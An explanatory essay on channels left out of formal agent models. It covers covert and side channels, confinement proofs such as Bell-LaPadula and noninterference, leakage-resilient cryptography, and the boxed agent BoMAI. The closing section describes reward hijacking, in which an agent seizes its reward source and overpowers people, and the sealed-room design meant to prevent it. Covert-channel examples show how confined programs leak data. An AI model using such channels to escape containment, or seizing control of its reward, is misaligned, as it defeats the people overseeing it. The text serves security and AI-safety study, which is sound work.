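# Unmodelled input and output channels of formal agents

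## The agent model and the channels it leaves out

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Formal models of agents list the actions the system can take and the observations it can receive, and treat these as its only connections to the rest of the world. A physical computer has many other connections. It draws power, takes time, heats up, hums and gives off radio waves, and its circuits respond to the temperature and voltage around them. Someone who measures the power draw may learn what a program is computing, and someone who disturbs the voltage may change the result.

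Leaving channels out of an agent model is harmless for most purposes. It matters when people use the model to prove that a program cannot leak a secret, or cannot affect anything beyond some boundary, because the proof covers only the channels in the model. An early example in computer security is Butler Lampson's "confinement problem" of 1973, which is how to stop a program from passing on the data it handles. The same difficulty now arises in proofs about AI agents.

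### The agent-environment loop

In the standard model, an agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that scores how things are going. The model includes no other exchange between them.

The agent model uses a set A of possible actions, a set O of possible observations and a set R of possible rewards. The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far, written a₁o₁r₁, a₂o₂r₂ and so on. A policy maps each history to an action, or to probabilities over actions if the agent randomises. An environment maps each history, plus the action just taken, to a probability distribution over the next observation and reward. As Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter note in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), a policy and an environment together determine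 the probability of every possible history, which lets theorists prove things about the pair.

A very small agent might be a program that receives a yes-or-no query in each cycle and prints 1 for yes or 0 for no. Its action set is {0, 1}, its observations are the queries, and its reward could be a point for each correct answer. The program also holds a secret 256-bit key, which it uses to encrypt its own log. In the loop, the actions, observations and rewards are the program's only interactions with the world.

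At the other extreme of ambition is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal learning agent. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line, which in slightly unpacked notation runs:

aₖ = arg max (over aₖ) Σ (over oₖ, rₖ) … max (over aₘ) Σ (over oₘ, rₘ) of (rₖ + … + rₘ) × w

Here w is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Each q is a guess about how the world works that takes the agent's actions and outputs perceptions. A guess is excluded once its output conflicts with the history. Each extra bit of length halves a guess's weight, so simple worlds have the most weight. With the alternating max and Σ, the agent averages over what it might perceive next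 and picks the best action at every step until its last cycle, m.

No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, but AIXI's interface is what matters here, and it is the same as the printing program's. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that share exactly two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one, and the environment writes perceptions on the other. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and these tapes are "mutually inaccessible". The agent's calculations are therefore hidden from the environment by definition, and the model has no tape to record the time they would take or the heat they would produce on a real machine.

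Hutter explicitly sets computation time aside. One of his examples is a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher that an attacker can break by factoring a very large number. The task is easy in the theory because AIXI needs little information to learn the decryption, even though the factoring is extremely slow. In the agent-environment loop, the search for factors happens between one symbol and the next and has no side effects, but on physical hardware it would use a measurable amount of electricity.

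A partially observed decision process, in which the agent sees only some aspects of a hidden state, fits the same model because the hidden state still affects the agent only through the listed observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and repeat the common comparison to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game's world. Research on embedded agency tries to put the player inside that world.

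### Three assumptions

Applying the loop to a real machine takes three assumptions:

1. Influence leaves the agent only through its actions. Events outside depend on the agent's inner workings only by way of the symbols in A.
2. Observations are what the model says they are. If an observation stands for the temperature of a room, the number that arrives tracks the temperature of that room, and nothing else from outside reaches the agent's computation.
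3. Computing the policy has no physical effects of its own. Working out which action to take uses no time, power or heat that could make a difference to anything.

The assumption about actions and the one about computing can fail separately, though they are easy to merge because waste heat and power draw are such obvious ways for influence to get out. If the terminal clicks a little louder when it prints 1 than when it prints 0, a neighbour could hear the answers even if the computing were perfectly silent. If instead the processor sits in a perfectly sealed case with a thermometer that the designers meant to report the temperature of the case's contents at rest, hard calculations warm the thermometer. Nothing leaves the case, but computing has had a physical effect, which the agent receives as a misleading observation.

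The assumption about observations is hard to check by watching a system run normally. Cohen and colleagues describe a computer whose operator types in a reward, which the machine then stores in memory. The environment's "output" could be either the number the operator typed or the number in the memory cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two numbers agree in every cycle, and the history fits both interpretations equally well. The numbers differ only once something changes the cell. A sensor's long record of working correctly is therefore weak evidence about what it will report under interference that has never happened before.

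### Adding one arrow

The printing program illustrates how an omission affects a proof. Its processor load varies because it works through the key one bit per cycle and does extra arithmetic whenever the bit is 1. An observer outside the room records whatever they can.

A causal graph has an arrow from each quantity to every quantity it directly affects. The two graphs here share four quantities, which are the key, the printed symbol, the processor load and the observer's record. In the *sealed graph*, arrows run from the key to the printed symbol, from the key to the load, and from the printed symbol to the observer's record. The *leaky graph* adds an arrow from the load to the observer's record.

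Most of the information in such a graph is in its missing arrows. Cohen and colleagues state the rule that each quantity, given the values of its direct causes (its "parents"), is independent of everything that is not downstream of it. In the sealed graph, the only parent of the observer's record is the printed symbol, so anyone who has the printout can learn nothing more about the key from the rest of the record. If engineers also prove from the code that the program would print the same answers whatever the key was, it follows that the observer's record is independent of the key.

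In the leaky graph, the observer's record has two parents, the printed symbol and the load. Conditioning on the printout no longer makes the record independent of the key, because the path through the load stays open. An observer with a good power meter can read off the key after 256 cycles, even though the printout is still independent of the key, as the engineers proved. The code review and the algebra contained no mistakes. The faulty step was from "the printout does not depend on the key" to "the record does not depend on the key", which is valid only if there is no arrow from the load to the record.

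The extra arrow does not prove that there is a leak, because an arrow permits dependence without requiring it. The observer may, for instance, be too far away to measure anything. Every probability distribution that fits the sealed graph also fits the leaky one, but the leaky graph allows many others. A theorem about the smaller set may therefore not hold for the larger one. Restoring the guarantee requires showing something new about the load, such as that it is constant or that its effect on the outside is below some limit.

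Even a correct graph may not be enough to predict how an agent will behave if the agent learns. Cohen and colleagues base a safety theorem on a graph of an agent in a sealed room, but they warn that "nice" properties of such a graph do not immediately show that the agent will behave nicely. An agent acts on the model of the world it has learned, and that model may contain arrows that the designers' graph lacks, such as one running through the memory cell.

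### Side channels, covert channels and unmodelled inputs

Information can travel along the arrow from the load to the observer whether or not somebody sends it, and the hardware and the graph are the same in both cases. If the programmer skipped the extra arithmetic on zeros just to save time, the load reveals the key by accident. The observer is then exploiting a side channel, a physical by-product of a computation from which an outsider can learn about that computation. If a dishonest programmer instead added a pointless loop that runs whenever the key bit is 1, and told a friend to watch the meter, the two are using a covert channel, a path not meant for communication that a sender uses deliberately.

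The definition of *covert channel* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also requires a sender. In it, "two cooperating entities" pass information in breach of the security policy without exceeding their access authorizations. Ordinary permission checks therefore do not help, because the printing program is authorized to use the processor. NIST defines a *covert timing channel* as one in which a sender signals through its own use of a shared resource, changing the response time that a second party observes.

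The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) describes an example similar to the printing program. Two programs that are forbidden to communicate take turns on one processor. At each of a series of moments agreed in advance, the sender runs if the next bit is 1 and stays idle if it is 0. The receiver learns the bit by trying to run, which it can do only if the sender is idle. According to the guide, giving users separate processors does not close this channel if the processors share a memory or a bus, because the receiver can time its own memory accesses and detect when they slow down.

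Under one definition in the guide, communication between two parties in a real system is covert exactly when the security model forbids communication between their counterparts. The same physical path can therefore be covert under one model and legitimate under another, such as a model that lets messages flow from less secret users to more secret ones. Whether a channel is unmodelled also depends on the model. If the designers of the printing program added processor load to its action set, the load would become a modelled channel without any change to the hardware, and the proof would have to account for it. The guide adds that changing the model will not remove every covert channel, and this seems right for agents too, because nobody can list every physical quantity.

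Influence can also flow inward by a path that the observations do not represent. Suppose the printing program prints 0 if it has not found an answer within a time limit. Another user starts a heavy job on the same processor, which slows the program down, and it prints 0 where it would have printed 1. The other user has changed the program's action without sending it a query. In the graph, this influence is an arrow from the outside world to the printed symbol, bypassing the observations.

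Unmodelled input can be deliberate as well. The National Computer Security Center gives the hypothetical example of an accounts-payable program with malicious code hidden inside it. An untrusted user who isn't authorised to instruct the program sends it instructions over a covert channel, and the hidden code follows them and prints cheques for "questionable reasons". A proof that the program never reveals its data would not protect against this attack, which doesn't require any data to leak.

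### How much a weak channel can carry

A real power meter would rarely give the clean reading assumed above. Other jobs run on the machine, the supply fluctuates, and the observer gets some bits wrong. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon worked out how much information still gets through. The information received is the receiver's uncertainty about the message before the signal arrives minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both measured in bits. Channel capacity is the maximum of this quantity over all possible input sources. Shannon showed that with suitable coding a sender can transmit at capacity with as few errors as they like, and that no code achieves this at a higher rate.

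In Shannon's example, a sender transmits 1,000 binary symbols a second, and noise flips 1 in 100. The receiver gets 919 bits of information a second rather than 990, because it cannot identify which symbols are wrong. If noise flips half of the symbols, about 500 a second still arrive correct by chance, but the output is no more informative than a series of coin flips.

Engineers know this set-up as the binary symmetric channel. Each use carries a 0 or a 1, and noise flips it with probability p, independently each time and equally often in both directions. Its capacity in bits per use is

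C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

H(p) is the uncertainty in the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Its maximum is one bit, for a fair coin.

Suppose the observer of the printing program has a meter that misreads the load 45% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. H(0.45) is about 0.9928, so each reading carries about 0.0072 bits. If the program runs through 100 cycles a second, the observer gets about 0.72 bits a second, and a 256-bit key could leak in about 354 seconds, or just under six minutes.

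Near p = 0.5, the capacity shrinks with the square of the distance from 0.5. Halving the observer's small advantage, to an error rate of 47.5%, increases the time from six minutes to about 24. At 49%, it takes about two and a half hours. The capacity reaches zero only at exactly 50%, so adding noise usually slows a leak without ending it.

The ideal figure of six minutes assumes a sender with an excellent code. If the sender instead repeated each bit about 1,400 times and the observer took a majority vote, transmission would take about an hour, with roughly a 98% chance that the entire key arrived correctly. A side channel has no sender to choose a code, so the capacity is only an upper limit on what each use reveals, and the observer can work only with what the computation happens to emit. However, if the program processes the same key repeatedly in its normal work, it provides the repetition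 itself.

Evaluators have calculated such capacities for actual systems. The National Computer Security Center guide analyzes two covert channels in Secure Xenix, an operating system, running on an IBM PS/2. In one, the sender either fills the system's file-tracking table or leaves room in it, and the receiver tries to open a file and sees whether the attempt fails. This channel carries up to 47.63 bits a second, enough to pass a 256-bit key in about 5.4 seconds. The other depends on whether the receiver can delete a certain directory. It carries up to 0.512 bits a second, so the same key takes a little over eight minutes. Both figures are maxima because the calculation assumes no noise, no other programs running and no time spent synchronizing sender and receiver. Even at its maximum rate, the error-free directory channel is slower than the power meter that is wrong 45% of the time, because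 the meter allows a hundred tries a second.

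## Proofs about confined programs and the leaks they missed

Unmodelled channels became a problem for computer security once several people could use one machine at the same time. Early computers ran users' programs one after another, but the time-sharing systems of the 1960s held many users' programs in memory together. The US military wanted to keep secret files on such machines without clearing every user to read them. People worried about physical leaks from the start. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reproduces a 1967 diagram by Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a US research institute, marking where a shared computer might leak information. One of its labels is "radiation". The mathematical models of the 1970s left out radiation and also leaks much closer to the software.

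### The customer and the service

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who has to give confidential data to someone else's program, such as one that works out taxes. Lampson called this program the service. It could harm the customer by doing the job badly or by passing the data to its owner. The customer can detect bad work from wrong answers, but a leak usually leaves no evidence. The confinement problem is to run the service so that it cannot leak the data. Lampson wanted a solution that would hold for any program, even if some programs stopped working when confined.

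Several of the leaks on Lampson's list use ordinary facilities for storing and sending data. The service can remember the data until its owner next runs it, write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory, put it in a temporary file that the owner reads before the service finishes, or send the owner's program a message. Less obviously, the service can encode data in the amount it charges, because the owner has to get a copy of the bill. A standard form of bill cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

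The service can leak data even through files that it has permission only to read. Many systems don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it, so one program can send a signal by opening a file, and another can detect the signal by trying to open the same file. Lampson's scheme uses three files: one represents the bit, one signals to the receiver that a bit is ready, and one signals to the sender that the receiver has copied it. The service can send a stream of any length this way without changing any file's contents.

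Lampson's last example is system load. The service varies how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, and another program detects the machine speeding up and slowing down. Other users' work adds noise to this channel but, as with the faulty power meter, the noise does not close it.

Lampson sorted these leaks into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for information transfer. He counted only system load as covert. The term later broadened, as Millen notes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, and most people now call file locks used this way a covert channel too.

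### Lampson's rules

A confined program must be memoryless, so that it cannot save data from one call to the next. Lampson's simplest rule for such a program is *total isolation*, which means it cannot call any other program. This would work, but it is impractical because it rules out requests to the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages the machine. Even implicit requests, made when the supervisor fetches a page of memory for the program, can affect the load.

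*Transitivity* relaxes the rule by letting a confined program call another program that the customer trusts not to leak or that is confined in the same way. The supervisor cannot be confined, so it must be trustworthy. Lampson then had to explain how a supervisor could block leaks through the bill and the system load.

Under *masking*, the customer determines everything that the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. This includes the bill, which Lampson compared to a purchase order. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out what the job should cost, and the service may refuse the job. *Enforcement* means that the supervisor makes the program's effect on the covert channels match what the customer specified, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. An observer then sees a load pattern that the customer chose. Since this could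 use a lot of computing resources, Lampson also mentioned the less demanding option of accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

Masking works only on channels that somebody has identified. Lampson wrote that the channels through a supervisor are surprisingly numerous "but certainly not infinite", and that the designer must enumerate them all and block each one. He also doubted that any rigorous method would identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Without such a method, a designer cannot tell whether any channels remain unblocked. Lampson called his case a "plausibility argument" and, for its purposes, treated his own examples as a complete list because they covered every channel he could think of.

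The list may be finite for a supervisor's code, which has a fixed number of variables, but the physical quantities an observer might measure have no such limit.

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a 1976 analysis showing that no algorithm can certify the safety of every possible protection system, because the task is equivalent to the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Proofs about particular systems were still possible, and several groups were already attempting them.

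### A correct proof and a full disk

David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known model for such proofs at MITRE, a research corporation that worked for the US Air Force. The model gives a classification to each *subject* (a user or a user's running program) and each *object* (such as a file). A subject may not read an object classified above its own clearance ("no read up"). The other main rule, the *\*-property* (pronounced "star property", also known as "no write down"), lets a subject that is reading one object write to another only if the second is classified at least as high as the first. This rule stops a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden malicious function, from copying secret data into an unclassified file.

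A state is secure if every access in progress obeys both rules and a table of individual permissions. According to the model's Basic Security Theorem, if the initial state is secure and every change of state preserves the rules, the system never reaches an insecure state. The proof is by induction on state changes, so an engineer can check each kind of request once instead of every possible history. Roger Schell, an Air Force officer who had backed the research, told an Air Force audience in 1979 that theorems of this kind made a design "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never thought of. Bell and LaPadula had been more careful and added provisos about covert channels.

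Lipner, in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), held that two access rules, the \*-property and an older "high water mark" rule, could each close storage channels. The older rule gives each new object the classification of the most secret object its creator has read. Saltzer, in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), pointed out that the high water mark rule opens a new channel. If programs with lower clearance can detect that an object exists, a confined program can send them a ten-bit message by creating between 0 and 1,023 objects. Saltzer recommended the \*-property instead and suggested renaming it the "confinement property".

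Millen's experience at MITRE suggests that this name would have been too strong. MITRE was building a security kernel (a small core of software that checks every request for access) for a PDP-11/45 computer. MacKenzie and Pottinger put its size at only about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. According to *Security Kernel validation in practice*, the first step in proving it correct was to check a formal specification of the program against axioms for a secure system. Millen had just finished proving that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model when Lee Schiller, the kernel's designer, explained at a meeting that a highly classified process could signal to a less classified one by using up the disk quota. Millen recalls finding this "profoundly disturbing".

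A simplified version of the channel shows how the leak was possible despite the proof. Suppose the disk has one free block, and call the two processes High and Low. To send a 1, High takes the block for one of its files, and to send a 0 it does nothing. Low then requests a block. The kernel grants the request if the bit is 0 and reports that the disk is full if it is 1, so Low receives the bit. High writes only to a high file, and Low accesses only low files. Every access obeys the rules, so every state is secure in the model's sense, as the theorem requires.

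The theorem is about accesses to objects, so proving that no information passes from High to Low also requires assuming that information passes only through accesses to objects on the list. The number of free blocks was part of the kernel's own bookkeeping, and nobody had listed it. MacKenzie and Pottinger call the idea of a covert channel "parasitic" on security modelling because it covers whatever ways of transferring information a formal model leaves out.

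Adding the number of free blocks to the list of objects would have exposed the problem. If this number is classified low, High is not allowed to change it and so cannot take any blocks. If it is classified high, Low is not allowed to learn it, so the kernel cannot tell Low that the disk is full. The rules therefore prevent High and Low from sharing one pool of blocks in the ordinary way. Each needs a fixed allotment, which wastes space whenever one has run out and the other has blocks to spare.

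Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, recommend fixed allotments as one way to avoid covert channels. They also discuss a more extreme separation, in which each level has its own unconnected hardware and people carry data between levels. They call such systems inherently free of covert channels. That is true of the electronic connections, but machines in the same room still share the air and often a power supply.

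Like the disk quota, shared main memory can leak information. On Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, T. H. Van Vleck recalls telling a colleague, Bob Mullen, in about 1976 that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later Mullen showed him two processes on a busy Multics machine at MIT. When someone typed a phrase into one, the other printed it a few seconds later, with an occasional X in place of a letter. The sender either read certain pages of a public file, which brought them into main memory, or left them alone. The receiver read the same pages and timed how long they took to arrive. Multics already had mandatory access controls, but both processes only read a file they had permission to read and checked the clock. Van Vleck concluded that any resource the system shares dynamically is a channel.

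### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition of security that compares what Low sees when High is active with what Low would have seen if High had done nothing. The definition does not depend on listing the right objects.

Take a deterministic machine that starts in a fixed state and changes state with each command. Let α be any sequence of commands from High and Low, and let run(α) be the state after them. Let purge(α) be the same sequence with all of High's commands deleted. Finally, let out(s, a) be the reply that Low receives on giving command a in state s. High does not interfere with Low if, for every sequence α and every Low command a,

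out(run(α), a) = out(run(purge(α)), a).

In the disk example, let α consist of one command, in which High takes the last free block, and let a be Low's request for a block. After α, the reply is "full". The purged sequence is empty, so the block is still free and the reply is "granted". The replies differ, so the machine fails the test. This test improves on the access rules because it detects the leak even though nobody classified the number of free blocks.

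Now give High and Low separate allotments of 50 blocks each. To prove noninterference, define Low's *view* of a state as the number of blocks Low holds, and check each kind of command:

- Low's replies depend only on the view.
- High's commands leave the view unchanged.
- Low's commands change the view in a way that depends only on the view itself.

By induction, the view is the same after α as after purge(α), because a High command changes neither view and a Low command changes both in the same way. The replies are therefore the same too. Results like this, which reduce a claim about all sequences to checks on single commands, are called *unwinding theorems*.

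Suppose, however, that both allotments are on the same physical disk. High can send the disk's arm to the far side, so that Low's next request takes, say, 12 milliseconds instead of 4. The reply is "granted" either way and the proof is still correct, but Low can read a bit from the delay. If the modeller redefines out so that a reply includes its delay, the same machine fails the test. The definition removed the need to list the places where information might be stored, but the modeller must still list what Low observes.

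Time is especially easy to leave out because of how purging works. The model has an order of events but no clock, so deleting a thousand High commands from a sequence does not make Low's next reply come any sooner. The engineers' proof about the printing program was in effect a noninterference proof too. In it, the key was High's input, and Low observed the printout but not the power meter.

Rushby's *Proof of Separability* (1982) set a requirement that sounds stronger, that each user of a shared machine must perceive behaviour indistinguishable from that of a machine serving that user alone. But a proof needs a formal account of what the user perceives, and that account can also omit channels. Decades later, *seL4* reported a proof of a version of noninterference for 8,830 lines of working kernel code, but this proof also does not cover some covert channels.

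One could instead try to make Low's clock agree with the model. Lipner suggested giving each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activity, so High's use of the machine would not affect it. The difficulty, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, is that users also have a sense of time from outside the system. Someone at a terminal can look at a wristwatch, for example. Lipner concluded that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably, and might be impossible wherever programs share physical resources. Some later designers settled for adding random errors to the clock, a technique called "fuzzy time".

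### Leaks that do not exist

A model can also report leaks where there are none. Millen (1978), in *Causal System Security*, gives a two-line program:

U2 := U1
S2 := S1

Suppose the U variables are unclassified and the S variables are secret. The program violates the \*-property because it must read S1 and write to U2. But U2 receives only the value of U1, so no secret data reaches it. The \*-property is sufficient for security but not necessary, and Millen found that it usually fails when engineers apply it directly to kernel code.

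Millen instead defined a compromise as the ability to use low outputs to rule out at least one possible value of a high input. In the one-line program b := a, seeing that b is 1 rules out that a was 0. In the two-line program, no value of U2 rules out any value of S1, so there is no compromise.

Tools that trace information through a program's text make similar mistakes. Under the rules that Dorothy Denning and Peter Denning developed, an assignment may carry information from the variables on its right to the one on its left, and a conditional may carry information from its condition to every variable that its branches might change. If a program tests a secret bit and sets y to 0 either way, the rules report a flow from the bit to y, although y is always 0. Researchers called these false reports "formal flows".

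Noninterference proofs give fewer false alarms, but an unwinding proof can still give one if the modeller chooses the wrong view. Suppose Low's view of the disk with separate allotments includes the total number of blocks in use. High's commands change that total, so the check fails and suggests a leak, even though none of Low's replies depends on the total.

A method that errs toward false alarms can rule out missed leaks only in the channels it models. A tool can raise a false alarm about y and still miss a leak through the disk arm because the specification has no variable for the arm's position.

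The same limit applies to more practical search methods. In Richard Kemmerer's Shared Resource Matrix, each row is a resource, each column is an operation, and each cell records whether the operation reads or changes the resource. An analyst looks for resources that High can change in ways Low can detect. The matrix makes Lampson's enumeration systematic, but somebody still has to list the resources. Almost twenty years after Lampson's note, Proctor and Neumann considered it generally infeasible to identify all of a system's covert channels, and observed that formal methods tend to miss timing channels.

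### Writing the leak into the model

When nobody can list all the ways a system will leak, designers can try to limit how fast it leaks, but even a slow channel can pass a short key in minutes. Cryptographers instead assumed that the device leaks and tried to design it so that the leaked bits are of little use.

Micali and Reyzin, in *Physically Observable Cryptography* (2004), argued that standard cryptographic theory considers only abstract computation, which is why attackers with a power meter or an antenna can break systems that are mathematically unbreakable. They proposed a model of computation that includes physical observation. One of its axioms is that only computation leaks information, which means that data sitting untouched in memory does not leak.

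In *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (2008), Dziembowski and Pietrzak used this axiom to build a stream cipher, which stretches a short secret key into a long series of random-looking bits. The cipher works in rounds, and in each one the attacker chooses any function that a computer could efficiently calculate from the data in use and receives its output of up to λ bits. This function represents every possible instrument, known or unknown, so the designer no longer has to list the channels.

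Without the limit λ, the attacker could choose the function that outputs the whole key. Even with a limit, a key that never changes is not safe. If the key has 256 bits and λ is 8, the attacker can learn a different 8 bits each round and have the whole key after 32 rounds. The cipher therefore has to keep changing its secret state.

Changing the state is not enough, because of what Dziembowski and Pietrzak call the key-precomputation attack. If each state determines the next, a function applied in round 1 can compute the state after round 32 and output its first 8 bits. The function for round 2 outputs the next 8 bits of that same state, and so on. By the time the cipher reaches that state, the attacker already has all of it.

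The axiom blocks this attack. The cipher keeps its secret in two parts of memory and uses them in alternate rounds. The attacker's function receives only the part in use, so it cannot compute future states, which depend on both parts. Dziembowski and Pietrzak proved that each round's output looks random to an attacker who has seen all the earlier outputs and leakage, even if the total leakage is much larger than the memory. The λ that the cipher can tolerate depends on the strength of its pseudorandom generator. With a strong enough generator, λ can be a constant fraction of the state's size.

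These results apply only if the hardware satisfies the axiom. The idle part of memory may leak a little, as long as its leakage is independent of the active part's. An engineer would have to rule out interactions between the two, such as activity in one circuit changing how its neighbour leaks.

A more basic objection is that the axiom is false for some known attacks. In a cold-boot attack, someone cuts a computer's power and reads the memory chips before their contents fade, including keys that no program was using at the time. The blog post *On Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (2012) describes an encryption scheme that Adi Akavia, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan developed in response. It stays secure even if an attacker learns the output of a function applied to the entire key, for instance half of the key's bits. Its drawback is that total leakage over the life of the key must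 stay within a limit fixed in advance.

According to *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks* (2010), earlier schemes that allowed any kind of leakage capped the total, while those that allowed leakage to continue indefinitely restricted its kind, often with the axiom. *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket*, from the same year, avoids both restrictions. In its schemes, the device periodically replaces its secret key, and the attacker may learn a constant fraction of the whole secret memory between replacements.

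*Cryptography Against Continual Memory Leakage* (Kalai and Chen, 2011) explains how a device can replace its secret key. Many secret keys match the same public key, so the device can switch from one to another without telling anybody. The switch has to use fresh random numbers, because an attacker who could predict the next key could repeat the precomputation attack. The schemes in the lecture assume these random numbers do not leak, but the lecture cites newer schemes that relax this assumption too.

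All of these theorems still need a value for λ, and no proof can supply it. A record of a chip's power use during one encryption may contain thousands of readings, far more than λ bits of data. The engineer has to argue that the readings reveal no more about the secret than λ bits could, and that this will remain true with better instruments. Only physical measurements can support that claim. Even so, a leakage-resilient cipher can tolerate channels that nobody has thought of, provided that the total leakage in each round stays within the limit and fits the model's other assumptions, whereas a single unlisted channel was enough to invalidate the conclusion that people drew from the Bell-LaPadula theorem.

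These guarantees protect a secret from someone who observes the device, but not the computation from someone who disturbs it, for example by changing the supply voltage. Dziembowski and Pietrzak point to separate work on that problem by Yuval Ishai and colleagues, who showed how to convert a circuit into one that withstands an attacker who can read the values on a limited number of its wires. A later version withstands an attacker who can change those values. The converted circuits need special components that generate random bits.

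## Safety proofs for AI agents that assume a sealed interface

Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI) is the agent in the sealed room whose causal graph came up earlier. Its safety theorem is meant to protect people outside the room from the agent by removing the agent's reasons to affect them. Most proofs in computer security instead protect a secret from people outside the system.

Cohen and colleagues designed BoMAI in response to what they call reward hijacking. If an agent is capable enough, the best way for it to maximise its reward over a long future would be to seize control of whatever supplies the reward and overpower anyone who might take that control back. Their work contains both a theorem that BoMAI eventually has no incentive to do this and a design for the building that the theorem requires, so the two can be compared.

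### Episodes in a sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with a human operator and works in episodes of m steps. In each step, it shows a short text on a screen, and the operator replies with a short text and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent is "myopic" because it picks actions to maximise only the current episode's total reward.

The room has one door, which stays locked during an episode. When the operator presses the button to leave, the agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and the door opens only after the episode finishes. If the operator presses the button after 60 steps of a 100-step episode, the last 40 rewards are 0. A time limit ensures that no episode lasts forever.

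Suppose BoMAI could talk the operator into emptying a bank account on its behalf. The operator would have to leave the room to do it, and by then every reward for the episode would be fixed. The money could help only in later episodes, which the agent does not value. The same reasoning applies to any other kind of power over the outside world.

In the causal graph, arrows run from the agent's actions to the state of the room, and from the room to the observations and rewards. Arrows connect the room and the outside world only between episodes, when the operator can enter or leave. So no path runs from an action to the outside world and back to a reward in the same episode.

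This guarantee is narrower than containment in the ordinary sense. BoMAI is built to give answers that can change the world a great deal once the operator leaves with them. The design should prevent the agent from choosing its answers in order to cause those changes.

BoMAI also has to learn its task. At the start of each episode, it picks the model of the world that is most probable given everything it has seen, and plans with that model. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead. These episodes become rarer as the agent expects to learn less from them, and in the limit the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. No computer could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

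### A model in which the outside world stands still

Cohen and colleagues first say that the rewards are set in stone when the door opens, then correct this to "set in silicon". Each reward is stored in the memory cell described earlier, and the agent may learn a model in which its reward is the stored number rather than the one the operator entered. It could then expect to gain by persuading the operator to leave and start a process that ends with somebody altering the cell.

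The designers therefore need the agent to favour the harmless model before any evidence separates the two. They do this by restricting how candidate models compute. Each candidate is a Turing machine that reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes observations and rewards on a third. It also has two work tapes, one with only ℓ cells and one of unlimited length. It can move along the unlimited tape only between episodes, when it cannot write any output.

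These rules do not disadvantage a model that treats the outside world as frozen during each episode. It computes what happens in the room on the short tape and updates the outside world between episodes, when its space is unlimited. The memory-cell model has a harder task because it must output an episode's rewards before the episode ends. Those rewards depend on what people will do outside afterwards, so the model has to simulate those events on the short tape.

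Models that need more cells have a lower prior, the weight each model has before any evidence comes in. The prior is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of cells the model needs and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. If β is 1/100, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with 10⁻²⁰ of the other's weight, other things being equal. That ratio stays the same as long as the two models predict the data equally well.

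A machine can also store information in its table of internal states, which the length of the tape does not measure. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) therefore defines a model's space as ℓ + log₂ S, where ℓ is the tape length and S is the number of internal states. It uses the logarithm because doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one binary cell to the tape.

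### The Eventual Benignity theorem

A world-model is *benign* if the reward it predicts matches some feature of the real world that the agent's actions in that episode do not affect through outside events. The reward the operator enters is one such feature, but a memory cell is not if somebody outside may later alter it because of what the agent said.

The theorem rests on the *Space Requirements Assumption*, which is that any sufficiently accurate but non-benign model uses more space than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment. A model counts as sufficiently accurate if its predictions are within a small distance ε of the truth for everything that will follow from the agent's actual behaviour. The intuition is that an accurate model has to represent the room anyway, so representing the outside world as well takes extra space.

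The Eventual Benignity theorem then states that

lim (as β → 0) P(from some episode onward, the agent's chosen model is always benign) = 1.

The proof combines the assumption with two facts about learning:

- With probability 1, the chosen model is accurate from some episode onward. This is a standard result for a Bayesian learner that has the true environment among its candidates.
- With a probability that approaches 1 as β shrinks, the chosen model uses no more space than the true one from some episode onward.

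To prove the claim about space, Cohen and colleagues group all the models that need more space than the truth into one mixture. Suppose the truth has more than c times the prior weight of this mixture. A model from the mixture can then be chosen only if the data are more than c times as likely under the mixture as under the truth. The probability that this happens infinitely often is at most 1/c. Lowering β raises c without limit, because the prior penalises every model in the mixture for the extra space it needs.

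In any episode late enough for both facts to apply, the chosen model is accurate and uses no more space than the truth. Under the assumption, an accurate model that is not benign would use more space than the truth, so the chosen model must be benign.

Lowering β to penalize memory more severely also lowers the true model's starting weight, because the true model needs memory too. That weight is in the denominator of the bound on how much the agent will rely on its mentor, so the bound gets looser.

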